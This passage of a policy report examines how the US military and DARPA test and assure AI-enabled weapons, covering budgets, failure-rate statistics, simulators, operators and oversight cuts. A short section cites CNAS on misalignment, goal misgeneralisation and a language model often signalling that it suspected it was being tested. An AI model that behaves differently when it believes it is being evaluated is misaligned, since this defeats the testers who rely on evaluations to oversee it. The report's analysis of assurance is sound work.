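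Spending would be a better measure of effort than the number of programmes, but the public figures aren't enough to calculate the share that goes to models. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives ANSR's budget for each year from 2023 to 2026. Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024) gives a single year's request for ASIMOV, a programme that tests whether autonomous weapons follow the Pentagon's ethical principles. The figure for AIR is DARPA's total investment, while those for SABER and AIQ cover individual contracts.

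| Programme | Public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | Over $132 million | DARPA's investment so far |
| ANSR | $46.6 million | Four fiscal years |
| AI Forge | $40 million | Unstated period |
| ASIMOV | $22 million | One year's request |
| SABER | $12.6 million | Three contracts |
| GARD | $10 million | One year's request |
| AIQ | $5.5 million | Two contracts |

Adding these figures up would mix one-year requests with totals for several years. Even a complete set would be hard to interpret. AIR has cost nearly three times as much as ANSR, but jets are expensive to fly, and much of the money goes to making agents that can win fights rather than to showing that they are safe. If all of AIR counts as research on assuring systems, more of the visible spending goes to systems than to models. If only its safety work counts, the comparison depends on how much AIR spends on that work,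 which DARPA has not published.

Comparisons over time are harder still, because DARPA has rearranged its budget. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) lists a request of $432 million for one basic-research line in fiscal year 2020. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists a request of zero for the same line in 2026, probably because the money moved elsewhere. The apparent fall in ANSR's funding from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026 may have a similar cause.

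Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) reports $974 million for a new project in 2026, more than a fifth of the agency's budget. According to HigherGov, the project funds classified programmes that public budget documents do not describe. Some of these programmes may well involve AI in complete weapons.

### Benchmarks and secrecy

Research groups can download the same public set of photographs, test defences on it and compare scores, but a fighter's radar data and a contractor's mission software are not openly available. DARPA often chooses open material for this reason. GARD excluded military datasets, and DARPA (2026) told CLARA's bidders that it had a "very strong preference" for open, non-proprietary data because teams would have to share their results at workshops and hackathons.

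Public benchmarks also influence which dangers researchers study. The National Academies found that research on attacks assumed unrestricted access to the model, but the usual protections on Air Force systems would probably prevent an enemy from getting it. They also found the datasets inadequate for simulating attacks on real operations. DARPA used much the same argument to justify its SABER program two years later.

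Secrecy explains a good deal of the focus on models in university research, but less of it in the military's own research. The Air Force has access to its own systems, yet its AI work had not fully reached the system level either, partly because of problems with its data. According to the National Academies, the Air Force collects huge amounts of data but rarely stores it in a form that AI developers and testers can easily use.

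Researchers can also study complete systems without secret information. Berkeley's tests of the taxiing aircraft used a commercial flight simulator, and Wong and colleagues attacked complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Both these simulators and the sets of photographs used to study models leave out much of what a military system would face.

### Short programmes and university teams

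A DARPA programme usually lasts three to five years, and an AI Forge project lasts at most one year. A small team with a deadline might reasonably choose work it can finish and publish, such as a better defence for an image classifier.

Short programmes can include tests of whole vehicles, as ACE did when it moved from simulated dogfights to a real jet in less than three years. But they limit how much evidence a team can gather. ACE's 21 flights took about ten months. At that rate, the 300 failure-free flights needed to show a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 12 years, and the developers could not change the software during that time.

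Companies have done most of DARPA's research, but academics are more prominent in some of the work on trustworthy AI. They wrote most of GARD's defences, and AI Forge exists to fund academics. The type of funding also matters. Grosof says CLARA's aim is to create new foundations in the Pentagon's category of basic research, so there is no reason to expect a finished weapon at the end of it.

Academics can publish research on whole systems too. Boeing gave outside researchers a realistic problem, the taxiing aircraft, which led to papers from Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere. Many of these papers were about the complete loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. This suggests that a lack of suitable test systems may explain the focus on models better than any academic preference for components.

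### Who integrates and who tests

Testing AI inside a military aircraft requires help from the company that builds the aircraft, the office that manages it and the crews that fly it. DARPA's role has usually ended by the time these people assemble the version that will enter service.

In 2023 the National Academies reported that the Air Force typically "bolted on" AI after a system had entered service. For example, it added Maven's software to an existing intelligence network, outside the normal process for buying major equipment. One speaker told the committee that a delayed flight test had held up testing of an AI component on the same aircraft. Another said a programme office severely restricted updates to the AI in its equipment. These are only two anecdotes, but they help explain why a developer might prefer tests that don't require an aircraft controlled by another organisation.

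The Pentagon's operational test office had begun to plan new ways of testing AI, but according to the National Academies, it lacked the resources, the expertise and some of the basic knowledge to carry out its plans. An official from the office told the Academies' committee that there were very few military examples to learn from.

The Pentagon has since published more guidance, including CDAO's frameworks for testing integration and operational performance. These frameworks set out what testers should examine, but the services still have to provide the trained staff and aircraft. Of the proposed causes, this division of responsibility has the most direct support, because the committee heard about it from people who did the work.

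### Requirements for an integrated system

Testers need to know what counts as a pass. A National Academies committee treated setting requirements for a model by itself and for a model within an Air Force system as separate problems. It thought requirements were hard to define even for a model by itself, and that integration would call for entirely new testing methods.

Maven shows how a team can proceed without a detailed specification. The team searched the Pentagon's records for an approved military need that computer vision could meet, then set measures that testers could check. It examined the data, tested each model alone, and tested the models in an integration laboratory and in flight. The military had set no formal performance requirement for the models. Users accepted a model when they and the team agreed that it worked well enough in operational conditions, compared with existing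 methods without AI.

That process went well beyond testing a model in isolation, but it depended on a negotiated judgement. That judgement would be hard to defend after a fatal accident, and another team could not simply reuse it for a different aircraft. However, the committee warned that under rigid requirements, testers might reject an AI system that performed better than expected because it missed one narrowly defined target.

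The taxiing aircraft complicates this explanation, because the requirement for the whole aircraft was much easier to write than the one for its network. System requirements are hard to write when success depends on judgement, such as whether the drone should keep following a truck into a crowded market, but much easier when success depends only on position and speed.

Researchers can report a benchmark score before anyone decides what score is good enough. A detector that finds 95 percent of trucks might win a competition even though nobody has worked out whether the convoy drone needs to find 90 percent or 99.9 percent.

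### DARPA's diagnosis in AI Forward

Better access, longer programmes and clear requirements would not solve the scientific problem that DARPA described in 2023, when it started AI Forward, an effort to find new directions for research on trustworthy AI. The agency identified three main needs: a theory of how AI works, a discipline of AI engineering, and AI that can work well with people. It planned two workshops, one online and one in Boston, after which participants would write papers on topics that DARPA might fund.

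In an interview for DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*, Turek explained the need for engineering by comparing AI development to bridge building. Bridge designers know how far a bridge must span and how much weight it must carry. They can divide it into beams, check each against a standard, and know how the beams will behave together. AI developers work as if they were building a bridge, driving trucks over it, and rebuilding it differently each time it falls down. Turek said researchers needed to learn how to divide an intelligent system into parts "that I can wire together" and predict how the result would work.

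This helps explain why even a system with no secrets is hard to assure. For example, the value of the world model in NEUSIS, the search drone from the ANSR programme, depended heavily on the planner that used it.

But researchers can partly divide a system into components, as the contracts for the taxiing aircraft showed. The method was hard to apply to the network because nobody could define its inputs precisely. Before engineers can combine claims about components, they need dependable claims about the learned ones, which is a good reason to study models.

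Turek gave the interview a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and much of it is about the unexpected abilities of large models. He talked about dividing up a system's capabilities, which could mean skills within one model as well as separate components. DARPA has since funded research on both, through AIQ, which studies how skills combine inside a model, and CLARA, which studies how learned and logical components combine.

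### Have evaluations displaced safety engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, see the concentration on models partly as a question of power. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with weaker methods of their own.

Safety engineers start from a particular use, identify what could go wrong and set a limit on acceptable risk. They then gather evidence that the system stays within that limit. Companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, often measure broad capabilities instead, for example with puzzles. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard test for vehicles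 in general.

One established scale sorts protective functions into safety integrity levels according to how often they may fail when needed. The last column below gives the calculated number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a function meets the weakest limit for its level.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failure rate when needed | Trials without a failure |
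|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | About 30,000 |

If the convoy drone's no-fly-zone rule worked in 300 representative tests, those tests alone would support only level 2. A model's score on general questions would not support any level, because it does not measure how often a particular protective function fails in a particular system.

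The main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models for military use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force evaluated capabilities and did not build on traditional safety practice. It ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation, which has published few details of how it will test systems.

Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that errors accumulate when one AI system's output feeds into another. A mistranslated phone call might contribute to the choice of a target, and other software might then estimate how many civilians are nearby. They cite an Israeli algorithm that estimated this from mobile-phone tower data but did not allow for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. An accuracy score for the translation model would not measure errors in the civilian estimate.

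Khlaaf and Myers West's critique identifies a real danger, but it does little to explain DARPA's record. XAI and GARD concentrated on single models before the military had much interest in foundation models, and teams in Assured Autonomy built traditional assurance cases. Khlaaf and Myers West draw mainly on companies' policies and a few military examples, so they cannot show how often an evaluation has replaced a safety case that someone would otherwise have written. They also object that AI red-teaming ignores the context of use. That applies more to attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers than to SABER, whose red team attacks a vehicle in the field.

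Their position conflicts with the National Academies report over how flexible the rules should be. The committee wanted to keep the principles of systems engineering but recommended looser requirements, which developers would work out with users. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set firm limits on risk, so that the people building the technology do not decide how many deaths are acceptable. The conflict is smaller for safety-critical systems, where the committee expected fixed performance requirements to remain, than for software such as Maven's, which only advises an analyst but may still influence an attack.

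### The case for testing models first

Some concentration on models is sensible. An assurance case for the convoy drone needs evidence about its detector, and a test on 10,000 photographs can rule out a bad detector without risking an aircraft. The National Academies noted that testers can do much of their work on AI before it is integrated with the rest of a weapon, so a late aircraft doesn't delay everything else. The committee still wanted the AI tests to be part of the test plan for the whole system.

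The same order makes sense for security. A red team can look for tampered training data and flawed open-source code before the model is installed. Once engineers install it, how they integrate it may expand or limit an attacker's opportunities, according to the National Academies. For instance, strict access controls on the convoy drone might prevent an enemy from querying its detector, while a new radio link might provide another way in. Testing the model alone could therefore overstate or understate the risk, so testers have to repeat the most important attacks on the assembled drone.

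Some systems also have fewer separate parts. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data directly into steering or flight commands. A convoy drone built this way would have no separate detector, tracker and planner, so unstable bounding boxes from a detector could not make a tracker lose the truck. Testing the network would cover most of what those three parts do.

Assurance of an end-to-end network would not cover the camera, the airframe, the operator or any safety rules outside the network. Such rules decided the outcome in some of Wong and colleagues' driving tests. An end-to-end design also removes the internal connections where engineers could have written a contract or placed a monitor. If a drone followed the wrong truck, investigators would find it harder to tell whether the network had misidentified the vehicle or recognised it correctly and chosen the wrong path.

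## What system-level assurance still lacks

Assuring a system with learned parts would be difficult even for an engineer with a complete aircraft, plenty of time and a clear requirement. Engineers lack mature methods for combining evidence about parts that fail together, reusing evidence after an update, and applying simulator results to the field. They also struggle to account for the operator and other companies' equipment. When failures must be very rare, testing the finished system takes too long, though in principle it could cover all of this.

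### How much testing a strict limit requires

Suppose the convoy drone must fail less than once in 100,000 flying hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is:

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

A drone exactly at the limit has about a 5 percent chance of flying 300,000 hours without a failure, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Testers who see no failure in that time can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the limit. One drone flying day and night would need 34 years, and 100 drones flying eight hours a day would need just over a year. A test plan that tolerates a failure or two takes longer still:

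| Failures the plan allows | Flying hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), which DARPA's ANSR programme supported, Bloomfield and Rushby write that some conventional systems have to meet far stricter limits, typically less than one failure in a billion uses. They explain that engineers meet such limits by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning.

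Engineers can reduce the flying hours needed by reasoning from the system's components, counting earlier evidence or using a simulator, but each method relies on an assumption they have to defend.

### Parts that fail together

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards, such as the monitors used in run-time assurance. They call this the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to assure the learned parts themselves through careful training and testing.

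Suppose the drone approaches the no-fly zone once an hour. A rule in the planner should turn it away, and a separate monitor should take over if the rule fails, so the drone enters the zone only when both fail. If their failures are independent, each can fail once in 316 approaches and the drone will enter the zone about once in 100,000 (316 × 316). Testers could establish each failure rate with about 950 failure-free approaches, or 1,900 altogether, instead of 300,000.

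Shared failures remove much of that saving. If both safeguards use satellite navigation, one jammer can defeat both. Safety engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fixed share β of each part's failures also disables the other. If each fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 316 and β at 5 percent, both safeguards fail together about once in 6,000 approaches, almost 17 times the limit. To meet the limit, each safeguard must fail no more than about once in 5,000 approaches. Showing this takes 15,000 failure-free approaches per safeguard. The total of 30,000 is still only a tenth of the number originally required.

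The 5 percent figure needs its own justification. Ruling out shared failures by testing alone would take the original 300,000 approaches, so the evidence has to come mainly from design choices, such as giving the monitor a different navigation sensor. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long failure records, but they have much less experience with pairs of neural networks. An enemy can also raise β deliberately.

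The dependability approach is harder to apply when the guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings. For such guards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different methods of perception, checking explanations and restricting the conditions of use. They conclude that these systems need assurance of the AI itself as well as guards, so the difficulty of specifying what a camera should recognise remains.

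### Confidence after an update

Suppose the drone has six components, and suppliers update each one monthly, on separate dates. That gives 72 configurations a year, each in service for about five days. At ten flights a day, testers could fly each configuration about 50 times. If no flight fails, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent of flights. Testing every configuration against the limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 21.6 million flying hours a year.

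Releasing all six updates on the same day would reduce the number of configurations to 12. Testers would then have a month and about 300 flights for each, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But an urgent repair might have to wait weeks, and if the new configuration failed, engineers would have six changes to investigate.

In war there may be pressure to update much more often. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports a talk by Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He expected AI updates within "hours and days" and warned that a model left unchanged while an enemy learned to corrupt it could be worse than no AI. He suggested that combat units might have their own qualified testers, because they could not always send software back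 to a central facility.

Automation can make some evidence easy to renew. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) recommends favoring evidence that software can verify automatically over documents that people have to check by hand. A computer can repeat a proof about the drone's planner overnight, whereas people have to redo a written review. Automation helps less with the detector, because an automatic test covers only the pictures someone has collected. The committee also expects AI tools to play a large part in most future software engineering, which would probably make updates more frequent.

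Testers can also count some of the evidence from an earlier version. If the old drone flew 200,000 hours without a failure, and engineers judge that half of those hours still count, they need only 200,000 more hours. But if the retrained detector has a new weakness at dusk, the old flights may not count at all, and engineers would have to test the new version to find out.

Engineers can also use proofs as a starting point. Suppose the drone's safeguard against entering the no-fly zone either cannot fail or fails at least once in 100,000 hours, and engineers use their proofs to judge how likely it is that the safeguard cannot fail. The table shows how many failure-free hours would raise that likelihood to 95 percent in the worst case.

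| Probability before flying that the safeguard cannot fail | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 294,000 |
| 75% | 185,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

The saving is large only if the engineers were already confident, so most of the argument depends on how they justified the confidence in the first column. A proof that omits a hazard, such as jamming, does not justify 90 percent confidence in a safeguard exposed to that hazard.

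*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to track what an update affects. The framework, from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, divides assurance into three phases: preparing for it, establishing it and maintaining it. Developers write a plan that includes how they will maintain the assurance case, and the system remains assured only if they do that maintenance. Revalidation can happen on a schedule or after an event, such as the release of a new version of the detector.

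If the assurance case records what the tracker assumes about the detector's boxes, testers can check a new detector's boxes against that assumption before repeating any flights. A chain of six components has only five direct connections, and replacing one component affects at most two of them. However, the drone's planner also affects the detector by changing the camera's view, and a wiring diagram does not show that connection. An engineer who overlooks it could keep relying on evidence that no longer applies.

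### From the simulator to the field

A computer centre running 1,000 simulated drones at normal speed would complete 300,000 hours in 12.5 days, so simulation could test even some of the frequent updates. But the results cover only situations the simulator can produce. Suppose the real drone encounters a situation missing from the simulator once every 10,000 hours and crashes in one of every five such encounters. It would then crash once every 50,000 hours, twice the permitted rate, even if the simulated drone never crashed.

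A few real flights can show how well the simulator predicts ordinary performance. Testers fly n missions, simulate the same missions and calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of results. If they also have plenty of other simulated missions, the real flights become as informative about average performance as this many flights alone:

n/(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, 100 real flights are equivalent to about 526, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to only 133. The method could give a good estimate of the drone's average distance from the truck, but it provides almost no information about a kind of crash that never occurred in the 100 flights.

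A simulator can also omit the people who will use the system. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, described this problem in DARPA's autonomous dogfighting work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said test pilots in the real aircraft switched off the AI in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation. The simulation may have predicted the aircraft's movements correctly, but it did not include how a pilot would react to them.

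*Safe and Effective*, Wallin's 2025 report for CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of possible threats. This would avoid duplicated work and make results easier to compare. But an error in a shared simulator could mislead everyone who used it, so testers would still need field trials and preferably a second simulator.

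The Pentagon has been slow to write such methods into its own rules. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, gathering user feedback throughout, and using digital twins, which are simulations matched to particular machines. GAO found that policies for urgent purchases and software included parts of these practices. The policies for major purchases and for the middle tier, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, largely did not, although those two routes account for most spending on weapons. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

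### The operator as part of the system

Improving a model may not make the system safer, because the operator may come to rely on the model and notice fewer of its mistakes. Suppose the detector chooses the wrong truck on 5 percent of missions and the operator notices 90 percent of these mistakes, which leaves an uncorrected error on 0.5 percent of missions. If developers reduce the detector's mistakes to 1 percent of missions but the operator now notices only half of them, the rate of uncorrected errors is still 0.5 percent.

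Those figures are hypothetical, and real ones would be hard to measure. In 300 missions with the better detector, the operator would face only about three mistakes. Estimating how often operators notice mistakes, to within about 10 percentage points, would take roughly 100 mistakes. Testers would therefore have to create them deliberately, and operators who expect this may pay closer attention than they would on patrol.

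CNAS recommends placing operators with developers early, when design changes are cheaper. This could have exposed the unacceptable dogfighting manoeuvres before the first flight. But it bears more directly on whether people will accept the system than on whether they will catch its rare mistakes.

In September 2025 the Army's armaments centre and the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university centre that works for the Pentagon, sponsored a workshop on AI and systems engineering. SERC's workshop report proposes "cognitive checkpoints" to preserve human judgement, and tests designed to reveal unpredictable behaviour when people and AI work together. For the drone, a checkpoint might require the operator to confirm the truck's identity after the tracker loses it. This would probably help if it happened once a flight, but an operator asked 50 times might start confirming without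 looking.

Another method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that pass between people and machines. Engineers ask what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. For example, an order to stop following the truck might arrive late because the drone's radio is busy sending video. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to AI that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, Jatho's team found unrecognised hazards arising from the people and institutions around the technology. STPA does not calculate how likely such hazards are.

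### Equipment from different suppliers

A system can fail even when every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures and attribute many serious accidents to them, including Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though a component fault may set off the system failure. They argue that engineers often draw a system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the wider organisation and surroundings. AI makes this harder because it can take over tasks that used to depend on human language or judgement.

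The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Ten systems from different suppliers form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If each system has two software versions in service, those numbers rise to 180 and 960. Wallin said at CNAS that practical testing would always miss some combinations, and asked how drones, boats and command systems would work together once operators had a smaller role.

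CNAS wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose how they built their products and which parts use AI. This would help testers find what it calls "hidden AI". If the drone's navigation unit contained a learned component that nobody had disclosed, testers would have no reason to check how it behaved in unfamiliar conditions. With disclosure, testers would know what to test, but they would still have to connect the products and see whether they worked together.

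Separate review teams can leave similar gaps. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Each approves the robot, but neither considers whether a printed patch could make it move dangerously. A single assurance case could reveal the missing claim if someone has authority over the whole case. The Pentagon would have to decide who has that authority for boats or drones that several offices buy separately.

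### Where the proposals disagree

The main proposals have different priorities:

| Proposal | Main recommendation | Approach to learned parts |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Surround AI with independent guards | Depend on them as little as possible |
| National Academies, 2025 | Apply existing software assurance | Commission a further study |
| CNAS | Involve operators and testers early and share simulation tools | Identify and disclose them |
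| Kapusta and colleagues | Combine safety, security, legal and performance evidence in one case | Revalidate them when they or their surroundings change |
| SERC | Use several layers of safeguards and search actively for failures | Test them with simulated faults before use |

The 2025 National Academies committee and Bloomfield and Rushby disagree most clearly about whether AI needs new methods. The committee found that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software enhanced with AI, and it gave no AI-specific advice because the technology was changing so fast. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the strongest of those practices depend on understanding how the software works, and that nobody understands a neural network that well. The committee partly supports their argument when it notes that an auditor cannot judge whether a network is safe by reading it. Its general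 advice is sound for the conventional software around the network, but it would be a mistake to treat the network itself as ordinary code.

A second disagreement concerns how uniform the process should be. Kapusta and colleagues designed their framework for all the ways the Pentagon buys equipment. Wallin worries that treating everything alike would slow down office AI, which needs much less testing than a weapon. The framework allows some flexibility by letting developers choose their own methods for assessing risk, but this could make two cases hard to compare.

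The proposals also set different standards of proof. Bloomfield and Rushby require a justified numerical limit on how often a system will fail. Kapusta and colleagues require the relevant stakeholders to have enough confidence that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk. This second standard is easier to apply to software that advises an analyst, where failures are hard to count, but it also lets officials under pressure accept weak evidence more easily.

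SERC agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby on layered safeguards but puts more emphasis on tests that try to disprove a safety claim. The workshop's organisers used Google's Gemini to generate part of the summary, so SERC's published conclusions are weak evidence of agreement among the more than 250 registrants.

The proposals could work together. Guards would protect against hazards that engineers can define, and an assurance case would record the assumptions behind the guards and when the evidence needs renewing. Someone would still have to pay for the tests and have the authority to delay a system that fails them.

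### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), the strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system pursues the objectives people intended.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made a similar argument about all weapons in November 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Delay can also lead to deaths, because troops waiting for new equipment have to fight with what they already have.

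Whether this argument works depends on how likely a serious fault is. Suppose releasing the drone's software six months early would save 12 vehicles, but skipping tests leaves a chance that a fault will destroy 50. Early release is better if that chance is below 24 percent, and waiting is better if it is higher. The expected loss is five vehicles at 10 percent and 15 at 30 percent. Commanders therefore need some evidence about the risk before they can sensibly accept it, though a short test might be enough to distinguish 10 percent from 30.

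CNAS calls the strategy's urgency appropriate but expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military use of advanced models. In its view, misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability because a more capable model may pursue the wrong objective more effectively. CNAS also warns that tests can miss goal misgeneralisation, one of the problems AI Forge is meant to address. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

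Those evaluations involved general-purpose language models, so they do not show that a drone's detector would behave differently in a test. CNAS acknowledges that researchers had seen worse misalignment in experiments than in everyday use. But the findings weaken the case for fielding advanced models first and correcting them later, because a model might perform well at first and still have the fault. A lack of assurance can itself cause delay. CNAS partly attributes the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic to differing views on how to handle reliability and alignment.

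### Cuts at the operational test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, which independently checks whether new weapons work, lost much of its staff while the department was speeding up purchases. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

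| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |

Reports of the size of the cut differ partly because they use different starting points. The order set a limit of 30 civilians. There were 126 authorised posts, but only 82 civilians and 12 military personnel were working there at the time. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the cuts at about 74 percent of staff and nearly 80 percent of the budget.

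Some of the 92 programmes no longer on the oversight list had finished their tests, while others had merged or ended. The armed services also have their own testers, so the shorter list does not show that the cuts left 92 programmes untested. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff at the office now had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise. The staff thought weapons were therefore more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The report identifies this risk but does not confirm any case of a weapon entering service with a fault that the office had missed.

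Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use faster purchasing routes, such as the middle tier, to avoid tests required by law. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of middle-tier programmes, but as of February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110, Military Times reported.

GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of these programmes, whether the office's director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data. The office had relied on a contractor's data, and GAO found that halting the contract disrupted access for about two months. Without old test records, engineers cannot judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies to an updated drone. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workload and staffing needs in response to questions from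 Congress.

On 30 July the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. The risk is plausible, but the restriction covers whole reports, not only their most sensitive details. Readers now need an official access card, so independent researchers cannot compare a developer's claims with the office's published findings. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation, and Military Times noted that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online.
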